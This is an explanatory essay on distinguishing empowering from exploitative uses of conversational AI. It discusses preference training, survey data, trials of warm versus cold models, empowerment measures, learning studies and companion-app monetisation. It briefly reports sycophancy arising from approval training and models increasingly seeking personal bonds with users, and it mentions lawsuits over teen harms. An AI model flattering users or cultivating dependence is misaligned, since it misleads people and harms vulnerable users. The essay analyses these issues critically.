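# Distinguishing empowering from exploitative uses of conversational AI

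## Conversational AI and the question of who benefits

Conversational AI is software that people use by talking or typing in ordinary language. Most of it, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known product, now runs on large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The same chatbot can be used in empowering or exploitative ways. A use is empowering when it lastingly or dependably improves a person's ability to understand, decide and act by their own values. It is exploitative when someone else, for their own gain, takes unfair advantage of that person's weakness or need.

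OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Blake, a technical program manager with several overlapping health problems, whose medical history was scattered across diagnoses, imaging results and surgery notes. Blake used ChatGPT to arrange these into a timeline, explain the medical terms in plain English and produce summaries to share with a physical therapist or trainer. OpenAI chose this account to promote a product, so it illustrates a good outcome but doesn't show how common such outcomes are.

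A second, hypothetical user of the same app opens it on waking to ask whether she will cope, checks with it before she answers a friend's message, and cannot settle at night until she has gone over the day with it. Each reply on its own may be kind and accurate. But she no longer rings her sister in the evenings, and she stays home from work when the service is down. A reader who saw one exchange from her history and one from Blake's might think them about equally good.

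### How developers make an assistant

Both people get their answers from the same kind of model, which developers build in stages, starting with pre-training. In this stage, the model processes an enormous body of text, predicting the next word or fragment of a word at each point. A procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can convincingly continue a medical textbook or a letter of condolence. But it is not yet an assistant. Given a patient's question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer, as if continuing a web forum thread.

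Human ratings do much of the remaining work. Usually the developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. Then people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Nobody could rate every answer the model will ever give, so the developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict what the raters would choose. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and in the standard version the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

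P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one, and if one answer leads by a point, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is about 73%. Once the predictions fit the raters' choices well enough, the developer has the assistant write answers, scores them with the preference model, and adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Developers now also use other AI models as raters and add tasks with checkable results, such as code that has to run, but it is much harder to check whether advice to a worried person is good.

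People who rate a model's responses typically see a short exchange and don't find out how the user is doing a month later. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated interactions, while people use them for long periods. One known by-product of training for approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

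### Three kinds of product

A firm can sell a finished model as it is, or give it standing instructions and a character and sell it as a different product. Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, divides the chatbots that the public uses voluntarily into general-purpose, mental health and "persona" products.

General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek, take on any task a user brings. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI, offer a friend, partner or character to talk to, and customers come for the bond itself. Therapy chatbots, such as Wysa, Youper and Tess, aim to deliver a psychological treatment or reduce symptoms, which gives researchers something definite to measure.

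The underlying technology can differ too. Older chatbots match what the user types to a narrow set of programmed replies, and Campos-Castillo notes that this design is still common for specialised tasks. A good result for a scripted program is therefore weak evidence about a therapy product that composes its own replies, even if both have the same purpose.

### How many people use it, and for what

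In February 2026 Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily, and 44% used ChatGPT (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). People use ChatGPT for many different purposes. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined OpenAI's automated classification of a million consumer requests a month. In September 2026, 28.1% of requests were for practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, and health and fitness questions. Another 21.4% were for writing, 8.8% for images and other media, and 4.6% for programming, maths and data analysis. The sample excludes business accounts and people who opted out of having their data used for training.

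Estimates of the share of US adults who use chatbots for health range from a fifth to a third, and question wording probably explains much of the spread. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 20% said in the February survey that they used chatbots "to get medical advice". When Pew asked 3,488 adults in June about eight health reasons for using chatbots, 34% named at least one (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports 32% for the past year, while West Health (2026), with Gallup, found one in four in late 2025.

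OpenAI's figures are global and much larger in absolute terms. In January 2026, its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* reported that one in four of the company's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, or about 200 million people. By July, OpenAI's figure was over 300 million. These counts may be too high because, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the company's method can count a person with several accounts or devices more than once in its total of 1.2 billion weekly users.

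Emotional uses are rarer among adults. In Pew's February survey, 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. The research organisation RAND found a similar share among people aged 12 to 21, with 19.2% having sought mental health advice from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). RAND surveyed 1,009 young people in November 2025, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026).

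Kirk and colleagues' figure for the UK looks much higher. Of 2,028 adults, 33% said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The question combines three uses, and the respondents had joined a trial that involved talking to an AI, which may have attracted people already inclined to do so.

The public is wary of these uses. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people who turn to them, 19% think they do more to help, and 27% are unsure. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, 49% think they do more to hurt. These figures measure opinion, so they cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

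### Why the judgment attaches to a use

People often seek companionship from chatbots that weren't designed for it, which is a reason not to take the simpler approach of judging products by type, such as approving of therapy chatbots and distrusting companions. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 68% of the people who sought company or comfort from AI used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a product designed for companionship. A rule that covered only companion chatbots would therefore miss most of this use.

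A product can also change roles. *Conversational AI for Social Good (CAI4SG)* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by how much independent decision-making people hand over to them and how much they are designed to respond to the user's emotions. A speech-to-text aid for someone with hearing loss is low on both. A symptom checker that recommends a level of care is high on the first and low on the second, and a mental health companion is high on both. Lee and colleagues describe these roles as points on a spectrum because a system may shift between them depending on the user's needs and the setting. If someone asks about a blood test and, ten messages later, about the fear of dying, the same app moves from a role like the symptom checker's to one more like the companion's.

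Who uses a chatbot matters as much as why they use it. Campos-Castillo draws on two sociological theories. According to resource substitution theory, people benefit more from a resource when they have fewer alternatives to it. In power-dependence theory, having fewer alternatives also makes them more dependent on whoever supplies the resource. Together, the theories imply that a person with no doctor and no confidant has the most to gain from a chatbot and is also the most vulnerable to it. Campos-Castillo says it is still unknown whether disadvantaged users do gain more, and chatbot use only partly fits the first theory. KFF found that a fifth of people who use AI for health name cost or access to care as a major reason, with larger shares among younger and lower-income people. But Kikuchi and colleagues found that health use was more common among upper-income adults (48%) than lower-income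 ones (28%).

The thing to judge is therefore a use, meaning one kind of person using one product for one purpose. A fair objection is that this could excuse developers too easily, since a single design decision reaches every user at once. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as simulated emotion or claims of lived experience. Another AI model scored them on a ten-point scale, and the average rose by 0.95 points a year, a change no user chose. This is a reason to judge uses more carefully, but little reason to stop judging them, because a warmer manner may have no effect on Blake's timeline and a considerable effect on the second person's evenings. A developer is responsible for the uses that its design makes worse, and identifying them requires looking at each use separately.

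### How to read the evidence

In a randomised trial, Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 adults by chance to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They created the versions by altering the model's internal activity. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment spreads lonely people, enthusiasts and sceptics roughly evenly across the versions, so later differences between the groups can be attributed to the version.

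A result means little until one knows what the control group, the group used for comparison, received. Here, comparing warm and cold versions isolates the effect of warmth. To study regular use, the researchers ran a second trial with 1,506 people, who had one conversation and came back a month later. Neither comparison shows how a chatbot compares with a friend or a therapist. The choice of control group matters even more in trials of therapy chatbots, because almost any attention may look good compared with being on a waiting list.

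An observational study records what people do without assigning them to groups. In the survey that preceded the trial, heavy users of AI were 11 times more likely than others to have sought companionship or support from it. Heavy use may lead people to confide in a chatbot, lonely people may use chatbots heavily for everything, or something else, such as unemployment, may cause both. Researchers can adjust only for the factors they have measured.

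Each estimate is also uncertain because it depends on who happened to take part. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repeated studies. Participants rated the warm versions 7.40 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 5.35 to 9.45. The difference in helpfulness was 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29. Because the second interval includes zero, the data are consistent with a small benefit, a small loss or no difference, but they fairly firmly rule out a large effect in either direction.

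Odds ratios cause more confusion. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 20% gives odds of 0.25. An odds ratio compares two such numbers. Kirk and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.98 per year of age for having sought companionship or support from AI. This small yearly difference compounds to about 0.55 over thirty years, so if half of 20-year-olds had done so, about 35% of 50-year-olds would have. The proportional change in probability depends heavily on the starting point. An odds ratio of 2 raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, but one of 50% only to 67%.

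Trials are poorly suited to studying rare, severe harms. An outcome that affects one user in 100,000 will almost certainly not appear in a trial of 2,000 people, and no ethics board would let researchers expose participants to serious danger to count the injuries. Much of what the public knows about the gravest cases therefore comes from lawsuits, several of which followed the deaths of young users. A complaint gives one side's account, written by lawyers to win the case. When a US judge refuses to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge has generally only assumed that the alleged facts are true, to decide whether the law would offer a remedy. Settlements also commonly leave the facts undecided. An allegation can still be important, especially if it quotes chat records that others can check, but it becomes a finding only when a court or other fact-finder has weighed the evidence from both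 sides.

### Five questions to ask of a use

The criteria for distinguishing an empowering use from an exploitative one are five questions, and the two people described at the start illustrate the purpose of each question.

1. What can the user now do? Blake can explain a medical history to a trainer. It is less clear what the second person can do that she could not do before.
2. Who gains from the user's weakness? A subscription fee proves nothing by itself, but it matters whether the firm earns more as she gets worse.
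3. How does the influence work? A reply can give her reasons that she is able to weigh, or it can play on her fear of being alone.
4. What happens when use continues, or stops? Blake could put the app away with the summaries in hand, whereas she misses work when the service fails.
5. Would the user endorse the use on reflection, knowing how the product works and what has dropped out of her life since she took it up?

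## Empowerment: when a person can do more than before

Whether a chatbot lets someone do more than before depends on what counts as being able to do something, and on what the person's current abilities are compared with. The definition of empowerment as a lasting or dependable gain in a person's ability to act by their own values draws on three lines of research. These began with different problems (how to judge whether people's lives are going well, how a robot could choose sensibly without a task, and how to find harm in chat transcripts), and applying them to the same user can lead to different conclusions.

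### Real freedom

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began the capability approach in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as travelling or being educated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of someone who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. A person who could easily vote but chooses to stay at home still has the capability.

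Sen objected to judging people's situations by their resources alone. How much mobility a bicycle gives a person depends on whether she can ride, has decent roads nearby and lives in a society that lets her cycle. Capability theorists call these circumstances conversion factors, and similar ones affect what people gain from chatbots. Blake's timeline is useful partly because Blake has a physical therapist to share it with. The same app gives much less capability to someone who reads with difficulty and has no clinician. The number of people who use a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of how many it empowers. Contentment is also a poor measure, in Sen's view, because people living in deprivation often cope by expecting less.

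Theorists disagree about which capabilities matter. Sen wrote of the things people have reason to value. Others define capabilities neutrally, so that the ability to pollute or to choose between two equally good washing liquids also counts, and judge the worth of each capability separately. Nussbaum listed central capabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, the philosopher Alison Jaggar objected that Nussbaum had paid too little attention to unequal power. That objection also applies to chatbots, since the company can change the product and the user usually can't.

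Health promotion has a narrower definition. The World Health Organization's 1998 *Health Promotion Glossary* describes empowerment as a process through which people gain greater control over decisions and actions that affect their health. If an app picks the right treatment and a patient follows it without knowing why, her health may improve, but she has no more control over the decision than before.

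### Counting options in bits

The capability approach is a flexible framework and doesn't produce a single number. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one, meant to apply to robots and animals as well as people. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle in sight, because they like to be prepared. The measure turns this preference into a quantity: how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive, whatever its goals happen to be. For a single step, *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the formula as

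E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is the action, S′ is what the agent perceives afterwards, and p(a) is how often the agent picks each action. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between action and result, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. It equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits.

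Suppose a woman has a hospital bill that she thinks is wrong, and everything she tries ends with her paying the full sum. Only one outcome is possible, so her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An assistant then explains that she can pay, ask for an itemised bill, apply for financial help or appeal to her insurer, and it helps her with the paperwork. If each action reliably leads to a different result and she is equally likely to take any of them, each result has a probability of ¼, and H(S′) = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. Her action determines the result, so H(S′|A) = 0 and the mutual information is 2 bits. No other set of probabilities for her actions gives a higher figure, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

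The formula takes a maximum because empowerment measures what she could do. If she always appealed, her actual behaviour would carry no information, but she would still have 2 bits of empowerment. Unreliable tools provide less empowerment. With two options, an assistant that mixes them up one time in ten reduces it from 1 bit to about 0.53.

Some evidence suggests that this quantity matters to people. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. But the formula doesn't account for how much each option is worth. An app that let the woman print the same payment letter in 1,000 distinguishable typefaces would give her log₂ 1,000, or nearly 10 bits, compared with 2 bits for four real ways of dealing with the bill. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge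 Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove more generally that an assistant built to maximise this quantity can give people broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal they might have, even when it could have let them attain every one of those goals.

The formula also doesn't measure whether the person understands her options. Suppose someone swaps the labels on the four forms so that every label is wrong, and the form marked "appeal" is actually the application for financial help. Four actions still lead to four results, so her empowerment is still 2 bits, but she gets the wrong result every time. A chatbot that confidently misdescribes a procedure puts its user in a similar position.

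Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this measure with one by Heitzig and Potham that is closer to Sen's idea. It uses a list of goals and the probability that the person would attain each one if she pursued it. Individual power is log₂ of the sum of these probabilities, each raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1, which favours reliable over uncertain success. With ζ = 2, four goals that she is certain to attain give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while four goals that she has an even chance of attaining give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. With the labels swapped, every probability is zero and the score falls to minus infinity. The typefaces do not raise the score, because no goal on the list concerns them.

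Somebody has to write the list of goals, and that is now the difficult part. An assistant scored on other people's attainable goals might do well by favouring easy ones, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of their measures is a safe target by itself. In randomly generated environments, they found that the measures' scores were correlated but ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

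### Beliefs, judgments and actions

A person may have many options and choose among them on the strength of a falsehood. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, built their definition around this kind of failure. They wanted to study conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, and for privacy reasons could analyse only single transcripts, which reveal little about someone's wider opportunities. They therefore asked how well a person is placed within a given situation, however limited it is. On their definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that

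- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgments are not authentic to their own values, or
- their actions are out of line with those values.

A conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it moves them in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. She might instead have the facts right, but come under unconscious pressure during the conversation to put economic needs above a forest that matters to her. Or she might want to protect the forest but, short of time, ask the assistant to draft her public comment. If the comment doesn't express her position,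 submitting it conflicts with her values even though her beliefs and judgment are sound. All three errors can also lead her to oppose a development that she would really support.

Sharma and colleagues' definition depends on what happens to a person's beliefs, judgments and actions, so it excludes several things that people often count as harm. Losing a skill isn't enough to meet it. A navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS still knows where the ship is and can take it where she wants. The loss matters only if the skill was part of seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them. A doctor who could no longer tell when a diagnostic tool was wrong would be more worrying. A change in behaviour isn't enough either, since most technology exists to change behaviour. Deference doesn't count by itself, because children rightly defer to parents and adults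 sometimes choose to hand authority to someone else.

This account and Sen's can lead to different conclusions about the same person. A prisoner who understands his position and acts by his own values is situationally empowered, although he has few capabilities. The woman with the misleading forest report has lost no formal option, since she can still submit any comment she likes, but she may use that freedom to bring about something she would hate. A good definition of empowerment for chatbots needs both accounts, because the same reply can give a person more options and distort their judgment in choosing among them.

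Authenticity is the weakest part of the definition, or at least the hardest to apply. People change their minds in good conversations, and an outsider who reads that someone now values jobs over trees can't easily tell whether that person was persuaded or pressured. Partly for this reason, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment in conversations, and only secondarily looked for signs that it had occurred.

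### Compared with what?

Every claim that a tool empowers someone implies a comparison with what that person could do without it. The useful comparison is with the best alternative realistically available to them. If they could have called an advice line, comparing a chatbot with no help at all would overstate its benefit. The benefit would be understated if the

 chatbot were compared with an unhurried specialist whom they could never have seen.

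Whether AI appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, who reviewed research on AI in education, describe a trial by Zhao and colleagues in which AI feedback produced learning gains similar to those from comments that educators had written in advance. A student who already gets such comments from a teacher gains little from the AI version, but one who gets no comments may gain a good deal. Gardella and colleagues gave 22 programmers either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or a human partner. Copilot improved their work while they had it and made the task less demanding. When the programmers repeated the tasks alone about a week later, performance had fallen further among those who had used Copilot. Working with a human partner was also a more positive emotional experience. The study is too small to offer more than a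 hint, but comparing Copilot only with working alone would have left out human help, which many programmers can choose at work.

A randomised trial estimates a tool's average effect across a group. It doesn't show what alternative any one person had, and finding that out requires asking about the person's life.

Using the tool can also remove the alternative. The woman who goes over each day with an app no longer rings her sister. If, a year later, her only alternative to the app is having no one to talk to, the app will look very good by comparison. The fair comparison is with the evenings she would be having if she had never started using it.

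### Borrowed and retained capability

What a person gains from a tool can be borrowed capability, which lasts only while they have the tool, or retained capability, which they keep without it. Blake's use probably produced both. ChatGPT sorted the records, and Blake would need it again to sort new ones, but an explanation of a medical term can stay with the person who read it. To separate the two kinds of gain, researchers test people while they have the tool and again after taking it away, and compare them with people who used something else.

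People can easily mistake what they do with AI's help for what they can do themselves. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, describes a Brown University course in which students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm that supposedly banned AI. The professor then announced a supervised final, and the average fell to 49%. The gap doesn't measure the effect of AI, because the exams may have differed in difficulty and many students dropped the course before the final. But it suggests that good work can be weak evidence of what the person who handed it in can do alone.

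Education has the best evidence on this, because schools care about what students can do alone. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review by Walker and colleagues for the AI Hub for Education, reports that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in the hub's collection provided strong evidence of cause and effect. The review distinguishes using AI to support learning, for example by having it explain new material, from using it to produce work, such as an essay or homework answers. It concludes that learning support appears more likely to help, although neither use helps consistently. The summary of Schwartz's Education Week article on the review, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), notes that almost all the uses came with caveats.

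In several of the studies, students did well with AI but worse on their own. In an experiment by Barcaui, Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Rismanchian and colleagues used the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment on an online maths platform. After the release, students spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems built around graphs. In supervised tests, their performance on the text problems also fell relative to the graph problems.

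The most detailed comparison comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly chose which students could use AI. The others had Google, Wikipedia and the college library, a fair stand-in for what students would otherwise use. Everyone then took a test without help, and came back about a week later for another test and a second essay, also without help.

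Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they led by 3.9 points, with the other students averaging 50.0%, and the uncertainty range for this lead just includes zero. Part of the first lead may reflect cheating, since students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of that lead. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

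They then read the chat logs and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for. The table compares two of these groups with the students who had no AI. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.2 would put an average student ahead of about 58% of the comparison group.

| | Had AI explain | Had AI do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Essay written with AI available | +0.09 | +1.50 |
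| Essay a week later, without AI | +0.23 | −0.14 |
| Test on the day, without AI | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| Test a week later, without AI | +0.24 | −0.24 |

The students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage disappeared within a week. Contractor and Reyes explain this with a simple model. Students normally have an incentive to understand the subject, because understanding it makes their essays better. When the essay will be good regardless, they lose that incentive and put less effort into both reading and writing.

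The students chose how to use AI, so those who delegated may have been less interested from the start. They were also only 9% of the AI users, which must mean well under a dozen people, so their later scores are very uncertain. Better evidence comes from six experiments, collected by Contractor and Reyes, in which researchers picked some learners at random and steered them towards using the same tool in a more instructive way. This raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four of the experiments and made no clear difference in the other two.

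Chatbots don't always need to withhold answers to help students learn. In a trial by Cao and colleagues, 199 US college students practised with an AI that either gave the answer and an explanation at once or started with encouragement and hints. Those who got the answer at once scored higher afterwards. This suggests that an answer with an explanation can teach, provided that the student still has to use it.

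Deming, who had expected AI to harm learning, became more hopeful after reading 75 studies: 49 were broadly positive, 16 mixed or null, and 10 negative. Such tallies depend on which studies are included. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports an audit that found serious flaws in published syntheses of this research, so the stricter Stanford selection deserves more weight. Deming still agrees with Walker and colleagues on the main point, that people end up with different abilities depending on whether AI explains something or does it for them. Neither can yet establish how long the gains last, because most of the studies are short.

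### When borrowing is enough

A tool can fully empower someone even if the ability it gives lasts only while they use it, as long as the tool is dependable. Glasses are a clear example. They don't improve the wearer's own eyesight, but they work the same way every day, the wearer owns them and notices at once if they fail, and learning to see without them isn't an option. Chatbots are less dependable because a provider can change the model, raise the price or close the service. Some philosophers compare Sen's idea of freedom to non-domination, which roughly means not being at somebody else's mercy. By that standard, an ability that a company can withdraw at will is worth less than the same ability from something the person owns, such as glasses.

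Translation is harder to judge. Suppose a woman who doesn't speak the local language uses a chatbot to talk to a nurse. If her realistic alternative is to bring her ten-year-old son to interpret, the gain is large. But because she doesn't speak the language, she can't check the translation. If the chatbot gets a dose wrong, she leaves believing the wrong dose, with no sign of the mistake, so her gain depends on how well other people have tested the chatbot. Whether she should also want to learn some of the language depends on her plans. A tourist visiting for a week doesn't need to, but someone who plans to stay and would like to know her neighbours may lose something over the years if the chatbot makes it easy never to start learning.

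A man has hurt his brother and asks a chatbot to write an apology. The letter is better than anything he could have written, and he sends it unchanged. He has done something he couldn't do before, but an apology is supposed to come from thinking about what one did, and his brother will read the letter as a sign that he has. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages drafted by AI, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". If the man freezes in front of a blank page, tells the chatbot what he did and why he is ashamed, and cuts the sentences that aren't true, the chatbot is helping him with a difficulty in writing. If he asks it what he should be sorry for, the letter may be just as good, but he won't yet have worked out what he did when his brother forgives him.

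## Exploitation: taking unfair advantage of a weakness

A company can take unfair advantage of someone even when its chatbot gives him a real gain. Philosophers have long argued about similar cases, mostly involving wages, loans and prices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) surveys their theories. On most of these theories, taking advantage of someone counts as exploitation only if it is unfair. Nobody blames a chess player for attacking a gap in her opponent's defence, for example, even though she profits from a weakness.

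### Bad deals that help both sides

Some exploitation plainly harms its victim, as slavery does. Other cases are more puzzling because both sides gain. Suppose a seller meets a hiker lost in the desert and charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is right to pay, because she may die without it. The sale leaves her far better off than no sale would, but $998 worse off than a sale at a fair price of, say, $2. The claim that the seller exploited her rests on the second comparison.

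It is hard to say what makes the price unfair. Requiring the two sides to share the gain equally would give the wrong answer, because if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she receives 99.9% of the gain and would count as exploiting the seller. In 1996 the philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed comparing the price with what the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side lacks information or is under undue pressure. John Locke had used a similar standard in 1661, when he argued that if anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, a merchant may not charge a captain 5,000 because his ship is in distress.

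Many companies sell companion chatbots, so a new customer may well pay close to a competitive price. A year later, her companion has a name, a manner and a record of what she has told it, and only one company can sell her that companion. If that company then raises the price, her position is a little like the captain's.

In 1987, Robert Goodin based his account of exploitation on a duty to protect vulnerable people, whatever made them vulnerable. In his view, exploiters seek an advantage when doing so is inappropriate. A company could therefore charge the market price and still do wrong by pressing a customer it knows is desperate. But need alone doesn't make a sale wrong, as Richard Arneson points out. A hungry person who buys a sandwich is in a sense vulnerable to the seller, yet the sale is unobjectionable unless something about it is unfair. Goodin's duty is still useful for judging chatbots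 because a companion app can make offers during a conversation, when the customer may be most upset.

### The argument that a use is exploitative

The case against a particular use of a chatbot has three premises:

1. The provider gains when the person keeps using the product.
2. The product secures that use through a weakness of the person.
3. The person gets unfair terms or ends up worse off.

If all three are true, the provider is taking unfair advantage of the person's weakness for its own gain. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that companion apps can fit this pattern. It describes an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which a firm that sells relief from loneliness can profit by prolonging it. The paper leaves out general-purpose assistants, whose makers have different incentives. It accepts that companion apps may ease loneliness cheaply, and that the harmful pattern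 doesn't affect every user.

### Does the provider gain from continued use?

Companies earn money from chatbots through subscriptions, paid features, advertising and data, each of which gives them a different reason to keep people talking. With a flat subscription, the company gains when a customer renews, but every extra hour of chat adds to its computing bill. According to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, against monthly revenue of just over $5.3 million. The company filed for bankruptcy in October.

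The company's heaviest users may well have cost it more than they paid. This weakens the assumption that every extra hour of use is profit, but the company could still have exploited them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who benefits unfairly from a deal has exploited the other side even if unforeseen costs then make them lose money overall.

Paid features tie income much more closely to attachment. Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026) describes Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation app with AI characters. Users spend coins on gifts linked to their intimacy with a character, and a subscription makes the relationship advance faster. The app took in $3.01 million in the 30 days to 28 November 2026, about 86% of it from the United States. A change in August made free coins harder to get, and monthly revenue still rose from $533,000 in August to $725,000 in October.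 At the extreme, Figueroa (2026) mentions a married man who spent $10,000 in an app on a virtual girlfriend.

Personal data can also be worth money. Muldoon and Parke cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots and report that over 90% of them sold user data to third parties. One chatbot collected information about sexual health and prescribed medication.

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by late August the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries, though The Information counted 83 countries.

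When the ads reached India in August, OpenAI showed them to logged-in adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not to those on more expensive plans. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* reports that the ads are labeled and appear separately from answers. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said advertisers can't see people's chats and no ads appear alongside sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

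OpenAI defends advertising on the grounds that it helps keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week. This matters because many of them could not or would not pay. The sums are also small so far, since $1 billion a year is less than a dollar for each weekly user. But the rule on sensitive topics depends on what a conversation is about, so it may not cover a lonely person who spends the whole evening talking about recipes.

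Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising like that on social media could raise this fivefold. An app would then earn about $110 a year, rather than $22, from someone who chats for two hours a day.

Helpful products also earn money from use. Blake, who used ChatGPT to put a medical history in order, may pay for it every month without being exploited. Earning from use therefore can't separate good products from bad ones. A more revealing test is how the company's income changes when the customer gets better, though even that isn't decisive. A physiotherapist loses a patient who recovers, but has a professional duty to aim for recovery, and the patient can tell whether the knee still hurts. A companion company has no comparable professional duty, and its customers may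 find it hard to tell whether they are less lonely or have only grown used to the app.

### Does the product work through a weakness?

Some companies have targeted vulnerable customers. Muldoon and Parke report that Luka, the maker of Replika, aimed advertisements at lonely men and at people who had experienced childhood trauma. The philosopher Evan Arnet observes that demand for an AI companion depends on loneliness, even when the companion relieves it.

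Distress and youth are weaknesses too. Someone in acute distress is unlikely to compare products or read the terms of service. Children have less experience of being sold things. Several families have sued Character.AI, alleging that their teenagers harmed themselves or died by suicide after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company has since capped daily use by under-18s at two hours and moved to ban them from open-ended chats, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026).

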